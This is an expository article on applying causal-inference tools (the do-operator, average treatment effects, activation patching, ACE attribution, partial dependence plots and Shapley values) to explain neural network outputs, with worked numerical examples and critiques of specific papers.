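# Average treatment effects and the do-operator in explaining neural network outputs

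## Interventions, average effects, and the network as a causal model

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference in an outcome between two settings of a variable, when someone sets the variable rather than just observing its value. For example, a drug's ATE on blood pressure is the mean blood pressure of a population if everyone took the drug, minus the mean if nobody did. Statisticians developed the idea for subjects whose inner workings they could not inspect. Researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks, which are functions with a handful to many billions of numerical weights that are fitted to data by training. They use it to explain outputs by estimating how much a pixel, a word, an applicant's income or an internal unit changed what the network produced.

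Any estimate of how much a change affects a network's output depends on how we define the change and what values we choose for everything else. The vocabulary of causal inference makes these choices explicit.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Ordinary probability theory cannot express the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who devised much of the notation in this field, uses that example in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009). The joint distribution of symptoms and diseases shows that they occur together, but not whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Determining that requires an assumption about what causes what.

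A structural causal model (SCM) is a way of writing the assumption down. As Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it, the model has background variables that it leaves unexplained, a probability distribution over them, and a set of further variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes and the background. A chain of three variables looks like this, with u₁, u₂ and u₃ as independent background noise:

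z = g(u₁)

x = h(z, u₂)

y = k(x, u₃)

Each line is a one-way assignment from right to left. Drawing an arrow from every direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, here z → x → y. An intervention replaces the right side of one line with a constant. Under do(X = 1), the middle line becomes x = 1, the lines for z and y stay the same, and z no longer affects x. P(Y = y | do(X = 1)) is the distribution of Y in this altered model.

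Statisticians in the line of Jerzy Neyman (1923) and Donald Rubin (1974) reach the same quantity through *potential outcomes*. Yₓ(u) is the value that the outcome would take for individual u if X were x. The individual effect of a binary treatment is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u), and the ATE is its mean over individuals:

ATE = E[Y₁ − Y₀] = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

Papers on neural networks often call the average treatment effect (ATE) the "average causal effect" (ACE). A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so medical researchers can observe only one of the two potential outcomes for each patient and usually settle for the average effect. An average can hide effects on individuals. Lecture slides from UPC in Barcelona (2014) reproduce a teaching example by the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins in which the outcome has probability 10/20 in Zeus's family both with and without treatment. The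 ATE is zero, but treatment may still change the outcome for some members of the family.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose f = 3x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are binary, each equals 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time because of a common cause. In observational data, x₂ is 1 in 90% of the cases where x₁ = 1, so the mean of f in those cases is 3 + 0.9 = 3.9. When x₁ = 0, the mean is 0.1. The mean output is therefore 3.8 higher in cases where x₁ = 1 than in cases where x₁ = 0.

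If we set x₁ by hand, the common cause no longer affects it, so x₂ equals 1 half the time whichever value x₁ has. The mean of f is 3.5 under do(x₁ = 1) and 0.5 under do(x₁ = 0), so the ATE is 3. The extra 0.8 in the observed difference came from x₂. The discrepancy is larger for x₂, where observing 1 rather than 0 raises the mean from 0.3 to 3.7, a difference of 3.4, while changing x₂ from 0 to 1 by intervention raises it by exactly 1.

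A common cause of this kind is a *confounder*. An observer who cannot intervene can still recover the right answer by the back-door adjustment formula:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The formula holds for a set of variables Z if X affects none of them and if together they block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Here the path runs from x₁ back to the common cause, then forward through x₂ to f. x₂ blocks it, so the common cause can stay unmeasured. The calculation for x₁ = 1 is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, as before. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, derive the same expression for the inputs of a machine-learning model and distinguish setting X from observing it. Observing X replaces P(z) with P(z | x), which turns the sum into the ordinary conditional mean, 3.9 in this example.

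Back-door adjustment is one case of Pearl's *do-calculus*, a general procedure for turning a statement about interventions into one about observations. The calculus has three rules, and the causal graph determines when each applies.

- Rule 1 permits adding or dropping an observation that has no bearing on the outcome, given the interventions and the other observations.
- Rule 2 permits exchanging an intervention for an observation of the same value, if no open back-door path links that variable to the outcome.
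- Rule 3 permits adding or dropping an intervention that cannot affect the outcome.

An effect is *identifiable* if the data and the graph together fix a single value for it, which they do when repeated use of the rules removes every "do". If no sequence of steps removes them all, the effect is not identifiable, and Pearl cites two proofs from 2006 that no other method would succeed. Identification can also fail simply because two inputs always agree. If the two inputs above had done so, the functions 3x₁ + x₂, 4x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂ would all fit the observations perfectly, and no amount of data would distinguish them.

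Pearl also sorts causal questions into three levels, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with a language model that refuses harmful requests. At the level of association, a researcher asks whether certain internal values predict refusal. At the level of intervention, the researcher asks whether overwriting those values changes how often the model refuses over a set of prompts. At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes one prompt with which the model complied and asks what change to its internal values would have made it refuse. An ATE belongs to the level of intervention. Individual effects belong to the counterfactual level, as do the probability of necessity (that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause) and the probability of sufficiency (that adding the cause would have produced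 the outcome). Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence from one level does not support claims at the next, and they find that researchers often break this rule, for example by reporting that a concept controls the output because they can read it from the network's internal values.

### A trained network as a causal model

A feedforward network computes each layer from the one before, with no loops. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is a random input and H₁ and H₂ are hidden layers. These equations already form a structural causal model (SCM), in which the input serves as the background variables, the layers supply the functions, and nothing else is random once the input is fixed. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) reasonably call this interpretation trivial.

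We can also intervene on a network directly. In an example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a tiny network receives the input [0, 1], computes hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. Setting the first hidden value to 1.34 and letting the rest of the computation run changes the output to 0.48, or "true". The intervention's individual effect on this input is the difference between the two outputs, 1.68.

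*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of factual recall in a language model with 7 billion parameters, describes causal analysis of a network as almost the reverse of causal analysis in the world. The researcher knows the causal model with certainty, down to each weight, can read every variable and can intervene as often as computing time allows, but most of the variables have no obvious meaning. Do-calculus is a substitute for experiments that can't be run. Anyone with access to a network's weights can run the experiments directly, so studies of its internals rarely need do-calculus.

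Knowing the functions also makes it possible to answer counterfactual questions, which combine what happened with what would have happened. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, compare models that contain functions with models that contain only conditional probabilities. Without further assumptions, the conditional probabilities give a range of answers to these questions, whereas the functions give one. For a network, finding that answer takes one more run on the same input, with the random seed fixed if the output involves sampling. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious and call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their caution seems right for claims about concepts, whose location in the network is itself uncertain. It applies much less to a claim about one specified array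 of numbers in one forward pass.

### What becomes of the usual conditions

Estimating an ATE from data on people normally requires four conditions. All four apply differently to a network that a researcher can rerun at will.

*Consistency* requires that the treatment be a well-defined intervention that matches what the data contain. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a paracetamol study in which some participants take a dose weekly and others daily, so "taking paracetamol" covers two treatments. Setting a network's input to 1 is a single treatment, but an intervention described by a name instead of a number can be ambiguous. "Switching off" a unit may mean setting it to zero, to its mean or to its value on another input, and these are different treatments with different effects.

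*Positivity* requires that every treatment value have a probability above zero in every group that the analysis compares. It fails when inputs are perfectly correlated, as in the example with three indistinguishable functions. An experimenter can still feed the network x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 and get an output, even if that pair never occurs in the data. That output may not be informative, because training may never have constrained it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises a similar concern about hidden layers, where a value taken from one run may be incompatible with the context of another. The effect can therefore be computed when positivity fails, but the failure is still a reason to doubt what the computed effect describes.

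*No unmeasured confounding*, or exchangeability, requires that treatment and outcome have no unrecorded common cause. A researcher who sets the treatment value directly guarantees this, as randomisation does in a trial. An experiment on a network improves on a trial because the same input can be run both with and without the treatment.

*No interference* requires that one individual's treatment not affect other individuals' outcomes. The University of Oxford's *Causal assumptions* gives vaccines as an example where this easily fails, since vaccinating one person can protect another. A network with frozen weights normally processes each input separately, so the condition holds. One exception is batch normalisation left in training mode, which rescales each example using statistics that depend on the other examples in its batch. In a language model, changing one word of a prompt affects the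 computation at every later position, so the whole prompt has to be treated as the individual.

### Inputs that stand for things in the world

We can know exactly how a network computes its output without knowing how the things its inputs describe affect one another. Suppose f scores loan applicants, x₁ records whether the applicant has a degree, and x₂ records whether the applicant's income is high. The two inputs still agree 90% of the time. If a degree itself raises the chance of a high income from 10% to 90%, then giving somebody a degree raises their expected score by 3.8, of which 0.8 comes through income. If family background accounts for the whole correlation, giving somebody a degree raises the score by 3. The network and the data are the same in both cases, and changing x₁ from 0 to 1 while holding x₂ fixed adds 3 to the score in both.

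Janzing and colleagues separate these questions by using one set of variables for an object's true features and another for the algorithm's inputs. An analysis of the inputs need not assume anything about how the true features cause one another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues likewise assume that input neurons do not cause each other, though they may share a hidden common cause. They defend this assumption for images on the grounds that someone can paint over part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels.

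An analyst who does want the 3.8 has to add causal structure to the network. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) notes that an ordinary network's own SCM has no causal paths between inputs, so every indirect effect of one input through another is zero. The paper adds structure to represent these effects. The functions that link degrees to incomes are unknown, and nobody can rerun an applicant's life with a different degree, so back-door adjustment, do-calculus and the four conditions apply again in their original form. The same is true for a concept such as the sentiment of a review, which may share causes with other properties of the text.

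### What the causal vocabulary adds

For questions that stay inside the network, a sceptic can object that causal language is an elaborate way to describe evaluating a function. The ATE of x₁ on f is the average of f(1, x₂) − f(0, x₂), which anyone can compute without Pearl's framework. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) argues similarly that an intervention in the world tests an unknown causal model, whereas interventions on a network's neurons reveal links to downstream neurons and so reproduce an architecture its builders already specified.

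This is correct as a point about discovery, but the vocabulary is still useful because it requires a researcher to report the *reference distribution*, from which the variables left alone take their values. Suppose g equals 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they match. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises g by 1 if x₂ = 0 and lowers it by 1 if x₂ = 1. The ATE of x₁ is therefore zero if x₂ is 1 half the time, −0.8 if x₂ is 1 in 90% of cases, and +0.8 if x₂ is 1 in 10% of cases. Until the reference distribution is specified, "the importance of x₁" has neither a size nor a sign. The choice of distribution doesn't matter for 3x₁ + x₂, because the effect of x₁ is 3 whatever x₂ is, but few trained networks are this simple.

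*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a causal query as a question about both a function and a distribution of inputs that represents the behaviour under study. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate, and the class of interventions that defines it. Naming the intervention and the reference distribution is a modest gain over "evaluating a function", but two studies that don't name them can report different importances for the same input and both be right.

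### Where researchers intervene

The simplest place to intervene is an *input neuron*, which holds one of the numbers fed to the network, such as a pixel's brightness or an applicant's income. A *hidden activation* is any value the network computes on the way to its output.

Large language models are mostly transformers, which have more named parts. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers at each token's position, the *residual stream*. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, each layer updates it by addition:

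new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several *attention heads*, which work in parallel to bring in information from earlier positions. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) is a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. McGrath and colleagues observe that a change at one position can therefore reach another only through at least one attention head. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another function turns these into probabilities for the next token. Researchers usually take a logit, or the difference between two, as the outcome Y. A head or layer between the input and that outcome can act as a *mediator*, and an analyst can split an effect into the part that passes through it and the part that bypasses it.

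The standard experiment on such parts is *activation patching*, which takes three runs. In the usual sequence, described in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), the model first runs on an original prompt that produces the behaviour being studied, and its activations are stored. It then runs on an altered prompt, and runs on that prompt again with one chosen activation overwritten by its stored value. Comparing the outputs with and without the overwriting gives the effect. Restoring original values in the altered run is called *denoising*. *Noising* puts values from the altered prompt into the original run, as in the experiments in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026). Both are interventions in Pearl's sense, do(A = a′), where A is the activation in one run and a′ is its value from the other. Each pair of prompts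 gives an individual effect, and averaging over many pairs gives an ATE whose reference distribution is the chosen set of prompts.

Suppose a network computes 3x₁ + x₂ by adding two hidden units, h₁ = 3x₁ and h₂ = x₂. It outputs 4 on the original input (1, 1) and 0 on the altered input (0, 0). Restoring h₁ to its original value in the altered run raises the output to 3, and restoring h₂ raises it to 1. Noising, which puts a unit's altered value into the original run, lowers the output by the same amounts, 3 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. Now suppose the two units equal x₁ and x₂, and the network outputs the larger of them. Restoring either unit alone brings back the full output of 1, but noising either unit alone changes nothing, because the other unit still equals 1.

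## The average causal effect of an input neuron

The simplest intervention on a network sets one input neuron to a chosen value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built an attribution method on it, that is, a method that gives each input a score for its influence on an output. The ATE compares two settings, but a pixel or a petal width can take any value in a range, so there is no obvious second value to subtract. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare the chosen value, α, with the average over the whole range:

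ACE of do(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

baseline = mean of E[y | do(xᵢ = v)], with v uniform on [low, high]

Here y is one output neuron, and low and high are the ends of the input's range. The ACE is positive when setting the input to α gives a higher mean output than the average over the range. Each α has its own ACE, so the full result for one input is a curve of ACE against α.

Suppose y = ab, where a and b are independent and uniform on [0, 4]. Under do(a = 3), b keeps its mean of 2, so the mean output is 6. Averaging over a as well gives a baseline of 2 × 2 = 4, so the ACE of do(a = 3) is 6 − 4 = 2. In general, the ACE of do(a = α) is 2(α − 2), which is negative when α is below 2.

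Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the uniform distribution because it assumes the least about which values someone might set, but they allow other distributions when there is a reason to use them. The ACE depends on this choice. For example, if one faulty record has a = 40 and the analyst takes the range from the data, the baseline rises to 20 × 2 = 40. The ACE of do(a = 3) then falls from 2 to −34, although the function is the same. Comparing two values of a avoids this problem because the baseline cancels. The mean output is 2 higher under do(a = 3) than under do(a = 2), whatever the range.

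### How the algorithm computes it

The algorithm first removes the hidden layers by substituting each layer's equations into the next, which leaves the output as a function of the inputs alone, y = f(x₁, …, xₖ). This preserves all of the inputs' effects because the function itself is unchanged.

When an intervention sets xᵢ to α, the other inputs keep the joint distribution they have in the training data, which serves as the reference distribution. They may share a hidden common cause with xᵢ, but the intervention cuts the arrows into xᵢ. The only remaining paths between xᵢ and the other inputs run through the output, where two arrows meet head to head, and such paths carry no association. The intervention therefore changes only xᵢ, whose mean becomes α and whose variance and covariances with the other inputs become zero.

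The obvious method is to overwrite xᵢ with α in every training example, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject this as slow, since each value of α needs a pass through the whole dataset, and as too noisy when there are many inputs. The second reason seems weak, because the sampling error of a mean depends on how much the output varies and on the number of examples, not directly on the number of inputs.

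They use a second-order Taylor expansion instead, which approximates f near a point by its value, slopes and curvature there. The point is μ, the vector of input means with α in position i. Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the slope terms vanish:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₘ Hⱼₘ · Cov(xⱼ, xₘ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ. For y = ab under do(a = 3), μ is (3, 2) and f(μ) is 6. The only nonzero second derivatives are those with respect to both a and b, whose covariance is now zero, so the formula gives exactly 6. The formula is exact for any function without terms above second order. For y = a + bc, it correctly adds Cov(b, c), because b and c remain correlated after setting a.

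The formula can fail for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Suppose y = max(0, a + b), with b uniform on [−1, 1]. Under do(a = −0.5), the formula gives 0, because the function and its second derivative are both zero at b = 0, the mean of b. The true mean of y is 0.0625, because a + b is positive for a quarter of the values of b. The derivation by Chattopadhyay and colleagues assumes smooth activation functions, but the network in their first experiment uses ReLU.

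Computing all the second derivatives takes a lot of computation for large inputs. The algorithm can avoid this by splitting the covariance matrix into its principal directions and estimating the curvature along them from small steps either side of μ. On a digit classifier with four hidden layers, this reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds. The results almost matched the exact second-order term, which validates the shortcut but doesn't test the accuracy of the Taylor approximation.

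Finally, the algorithm evaluates the expectation at evenly spaced values of α and fits a polynomial, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues call a *causal regressor*. It chooses the polynomial's degree by Bayesian model selection and integrates the polynomial over the range of α to get the baseline. For y = ab, the regressor is the straight line 2α. The fit also produces a variance, which measures uncertainty about the curve, not how much the effect differs from one input to another.

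Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, and some feed their outputs back in as later inputs. In those networks, setting an input at one step alters the inputs that follow, so the means and covariances from the training data no longer apply. The algorithm instead overwrites the chosen value in every training sequence, runs the network to generate the next steps, and computes means and covariances from the resulting sequences. To save time, it also uses the network's derivatives to estimate how many steps back an input can still have a strong effect.

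### The complaint against integrated gradients

Chattopadhyay and colleagues motivate their averaging by criticizing *integrated gradients*, a 2017 attribution method that they consider the closest of its kind to a causal measure. It follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input. At each small step, it multiplies the change in each input by the output's gradient with respect to that input. Each input's credit is the sum of its products, and the credits add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the line.

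For y = ab with the baseline (2, 2), they report that a = 3 receives a credit of 3.4985 when b = 5 and 50.951 when b = 100 (the exact values are 3.5 and 51). They call this misleading because a has the same value and baseline in both cases.

But the effect of a does differ between the two cases. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output if b = 5 and 100 if b = 100. If b is still at its baseline of 2, the same change adds 2. Integrated gradients gives a credit of 3.5 in the first case, halfway between 2 and 5, and 51 in the second, halfway between 2 and 100, because b rises steadily along the path. Its credit therefore reflects the individual effect, while the ACE averages over b and gives a = 3 the same score for every input. Explaining why a particular input produced an output of 300 requires an individual effect, since the ACE only describes how a affects the output in general.

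Averaging can also make the ACE zero for an input that affects the output. Suppose a is still uniform on [0, 4] but b is uniform on [−2, 2]. The mean of b is now zero, so E[y | do(a = α)] and the ACE of a are zero for every α. Yet raising a from 2 to 3 changes the output by b, which is nonzero for almost every input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also use the ACE to explain single decisions, by scoring each input neuron at the value it has in the example. Here a would score zero in every example.

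ACE scores do not have to add up to the output either. If both variables are uniform on [0, 4] again, then at the input (3, 1), a has an ACE of 2 and b has an ACE of −2. These sum to zero, but the output of 3 is one below the mean of 4. The missing −1 is the interaction term (a − 2)(b − 2), which belongs to neither variable alone. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this because they aim to measure causal strength rather than divide up an output.

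### Partial dependence plots

Statisticians already knew the curve at the centre of this method as the *partial dependence plot*, which dates from 2001. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) describes the plot, which shows the mean of a model's output as one feature varies, with the remaining features drawn from their own distribution. This curve is E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] as a function of α. The ACE is the same curve, shifted vertically so that its average height is zero.

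This undercuts the claim by Chattopadhyay and colleagues that no other attribution method gives a global view of a network. They add the fast approximation and a causal argument for leaving the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. Both the plot and the ACE average over input combinations that may never occur, a problem that Shapley values share.

Partial dependence has the same form as the back-door adjustment formula, with the network f in place of E[Y | X = x, Z = z]. Khademi and Honavar caution that interpreting the plot as an effect in the world still requires a causal model of the domain. In one version of the loan example, a degree raises income, so the back-door condition rules out adjusting for income. The plot then rises by 3, although an applicant would gain 3.8.

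A related plot, the *individual conditional expectation* plot, draws a separate curve for each example instead of averaging them. For y = ab with b centred on zero, it would show lines with slopes between −2 and 2, whose average is flat. An analyst who overwrites inputs and reruns the network gets these curves without extra computation, but the Taylor formula doesn't produce them.

### What the experiments found

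Chattopadhyay and colleagues first trained a three-layer network on the Iris dataset to classify flowers into three species from four measurements. Low values of petal length and width had positive ACEs for *setosa*, middle values for *versicolor* and high values for *virginica*. The ranges where petal width had a strongly positive ACE agreed with the thresholds of a decision tree trained on the same data. This is reassuring but not a strict test, since the tree was fitted to the flower data and not to the network's outputs.

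The second experiment used artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers clustered around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest clustered around zero in both. A small recurrent network with gated recurrent units (GRU) classified 98.94% of sequences correctly. For one test sequence, the ACE scores of the first three positions were 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while integrated gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2.

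Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked whether the zero was a mistake, since the third number is as informative as the other two. They replaced one position at a time with random values around zero in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. They conclude that the network never uses the third number and that correlations between the inputs distorted the integrated gradients result.

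The test supports a score near zero for the third number, but the rest of the conclusion is doubtful. Integrated gradients uses one input, one baseline and the network's gradients, and does not use correlations in the data. If the output didn't depend on the third number, the gradients for that number would be zero, and so would its credit. A credit of 0.2 implies that the output depends on it somewhere on the path from the baseline to the input, though not enough to change any decision in the test.

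The ranking of the first two numbers is also unsettled. The second ranks higher by ACE, but the first is ahead by more than 200 to 1 in changed predictions. Average test error weakly supports the ACE ranking. It was 0.01059 before any replacement and rose to 0.01068 when the first number was replaced and to 0.01072 when the second was.

Khademi and Honavar also used this design to estimate effects by only observing a network, without intervening on it. They generated 1,000 examples, recorded the network's outputs and applied six standard estimators from observational research, which reweight the examples to make one feature unrelated to the others before estimating its effect. All six gave the third number a significant effect, between 0.54 and 2.26. The network may not have been the same GRU, since they describe it only as a three-layer network from the earlier experiments. But if the network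 ignored the third number, the estimators could hardly have detected this, because the first three numbers are always close to 1 together or close to −1 together. Positivity therefore fails, and reweighting cannot supply the missing combinations.

Khademi and Honavar treat their result as a success because it matches how the data were built. By their own 5% threshold, however, four of the six estimators also gave an effect for the twelfth number, which has no bearing on the class. The approach worked less well on a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The estimated effect of one measure of pitch variation ranged from −4,804 to 23,826 across the six methods. With five of them, a closely related measure had an estimated effect of similar size and opposite sign, a typical symptom of two inputs that the data can't separate. Khademi and Honavar advise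 distrusting estimates that differ between methods. They intended their approach for networks whose weights are hidden, but they assume that the analyst can submit any input and see the output, which is enough to overwrite a feature and average the results directly.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to predict the course of aircraft landings, feeding its outputs back in as inputs. In one flight, a slippery runway had kept the pilot from braking in time. For that flight, sideways acceleration, forward acceleration, pitch and roll had large ACEs on sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown when measured over the preceding seven seconds. This was consistent with the flight recorder report. The ACEs for a normal flight showed no clear pattern, and integrated gradients distinguished the two flights less sharply. The comparison covers only two flights, and the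 report describes what happened to the aircraft rather than what the network computed.

The causal structure was most fully known in the last experiment. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits whose input consists of ten on-off variables, one for each digit, and ten continuous variables. They measured the ACE of each variable on every pixel. Turning on the variable for a digit had positive effects where that digit's strokes appear. One continuous variable rotated the digit, another scaled it, and the other eight had no visible effect. Inspecting the generated images confirmed this. The continuous variables are independent by construction, and the researchers averaged over random samples instead of using the Taylor formula, so neither the distribution nor the approximation is in doubt. The on-off variables are not independent, because exactly one must be on,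 so turning on the variable for 3 also means turning off the one that was on before.

### When one input causes another

The ACE of an input neuron excludes any effect that runs through other inputs. A recurrent network that feeds its outputs back as inputs links earlier inputs to later ones, so the algorithm can include those effects. But if the inputs are education and income, and a degree raises income, that link lies outside the network and somebody has to supply it.

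*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* does this by adding connections between input neurons, following a causal graph that the researcher provides. It then compares a value x of an input X with a baseline value x*. Z stands for the other inputs that X directly causes, Zₓ for their values when X = x, and Zₓ* for their values when X = x*.

direct effect = E[y | do(X = x, Z = Zₓ*)] − E[y | do(X = x*, Z = Zₓ*)]

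indirect effect = E[y | do(X = x*, Z = Zₓ)] − E[y | do(X = x*, Z = Zₓ*)]

In the loan example, the direct effect of a degree is 3 and the indirect effect, through income, is 0.8.

The paper describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true in this example but not in general. Suppose y = ab and a causes b so that b always equals a. Raising a from 2 to 3 raises the output from 4 to 9, a total effect of 5. The direct effect is 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 and the indirect effect is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. These add up to 4, and the remaining 1 comes from a and b rising together.

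Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the new connections stay fixed and the rest of the network learns from the recorded inputs. In the second, the connections reconstruct each caused input from its causes, and the whole network learns, with a penalty for reconstructions that differ from the recorded values. The method assumes that the inputs and outcome have no hidden common causes. This is stricter than what Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume. They allow hidden common causes of the inputs because they need only the inputs' distribution.

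On synthetic data with a known graph, the paper compares the estimated total effects with the true ones. One variable, W, influences the outcome only through other inputs. The typical error for W was 0.04 with the added connections, 0.09 with the 2019 method and 0.10 with integrated gradients. For X, which has only a direct effect, the errors were 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, respectively. If the added connections capture indirect effects, they should reduce the error more for W than for X, as they did here.

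The results on real data are harder to assess. For a dataset on car fuel consumption, the researchers drew the graph and checked each arrow by asking GPT-3.5, a language model, so the accuracy of the "true" effects depends on the accuracy of that graph. On lung cancer data, the average error was 0.54, compared with 0.78 for the 2019 method, but with a spread of 0.33.

More importantly, these comparisons measure effects in the process that generated the data. The 2019 method correctly assigns no indirect effects of this kind to an ordinary network. The new method also needs a network trained with the extra connections, so it can't explain the outputs of an ordinary network already in use.

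### Earlier work and other uses of the name

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe their method as, to their knowledge, the first causal approach to attribution in neural networks. A year earlier, in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) had used the do-operator to explain image classifiers. They intervened on features inside the network instead of on its inputs. They used small auxiliary networks to compress the activations of several layers into feature maps, then set these maps to zero at random and recorded what changed. Finally, they fitted a causal model to the results and computed an "expected causal effect", which compares an intervention with no intervention.

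In a network that detects pedestrians, the largest effect was 0.175. A feature that seemed to trace a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to respond to feet had 0.0007. The claim to be first is therefore defensible only for input neurons.

Later papers use the same names for different quantities. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) use "average treatment effect" for the change in output when they remove or weaken the weights leading out of a hidden neuron. They average this change over images of one class and test whether it differs significantly from zero. A negative effect means the class score drops without those connections, so they count the neuron as necessary for the class. This is a form of ablation, because removing the weights from a neuron to a set of later neurons affects them in the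 same way as setting its activation to zero.

In *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) define the "average causal effect" using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They replace some of an input's features with a baseline value, multiply the divergence between the outputs before and after the change by the absolute size of the change, and average over inputs. They call the divergence "signed", but neither factor in their formula can be negative.

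Suppose an intervention raises the probability of a class from 0.5 to 0.9 for half of the inputs and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 for the other half. The mean difference in probability is zero. The divergence is about 0.37 in both halves, so the average divergence, which Diallo and colleagues use, is positive. If the output were a probability, their measure would detect the hidden influence of a in y = ab when b is centred on zero, but it could not show whether a raised or lowered the output.

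## Shapley values and the distribution of dropped features

Unlike ACE scores, *Shapley values* always add up to the output they explain, which has helped make them one of the most popular ways to explain a single prediction. They come from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on dividing a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally. For a network, the inputs are the team members and the output is the winnings. A team can play without one of its members, but a network needs a value for every input, so a dropped input's value has to be replaced with one drawn from some distribution. Much of the dispute about Shapley values in machine learning is about which distribution to use.

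### Dividing an output among its inputs

A *value function* v assigns to each set S of inputs the output we expect if we know only the values of the inputs in S. This is the mean output if S is empty and the actual output, f(x), if S contains every input.

Suppose we reveal the inputs one at a time. An input's contribution is the change in v when we reveal it, and this can depend on which inputs we revealed earlier. Its Shapley value, φ, is its mean contribution over all possible orders. Two inputs have only two orders:

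φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

For n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum in the Shapley value of input i runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. The weight on each S is the share of orderings of all the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The earlier example y = ab, with a and b independent and uniform on [0, 4], has a mean output of 4. At the input (3, 1), knowing only a gives an expected output of 3 × 2 = 6, knowing only b gives 2 × 1 = 2, and knowing both gives 3. So a contributes 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages to 1.5. Similarly, b contributes −2 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, which averages to −2.5. The two credits sum to −1, the difference between the output of 3 and the mean of 4. The ACEs were 2 and −2, and the Shapley values split the leftover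 interaction of −1 equally between a and b.

Shapley's rule is the only rule for assigning credit that has all four of these properties: the credits add up to f(x) − v(∅), an input that never changes v gets zero credit, two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal credit, and the credits for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the credits for each function. All four concern v and not f, so they don't determine how to construct v from f.

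### Three ways to drop a feature

Write x_S for the known values and X_rest for the features outside S. Researchers mainly use three value functions:

- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], using a causal graph of the real features

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates the conditional and marginal versions with a table of data. For the conditional version, the analyst averages the model's outputs over only the rows that match the explained example on S. For the marginal version, they overwrite the columns in S with the example's values in every row, then average the outputs over all the rows. The causal version also changes dropped features, but only those that the features in S affect in the world.

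The loan example shows how far these can diverge. A degree adds 3 to the score, a high income adds 1, and applicants have both or neither 90% of the time. An applicant who has both gets a score of 4, which is 2 above the mean.

| Value function | Knowing only the degree | Knowing only the income | Credit to degree | Credit to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Marginal | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
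| Causal, if a degree raises income | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

If family background explains the whole correlation instead, neither feature affects the other, so the causal credits equal the marginal ones. Many authors call the conditional version "observational" and the marginal one "interventional", which is confusing because the causal version also uses interventions.

### The case for marginal averaging

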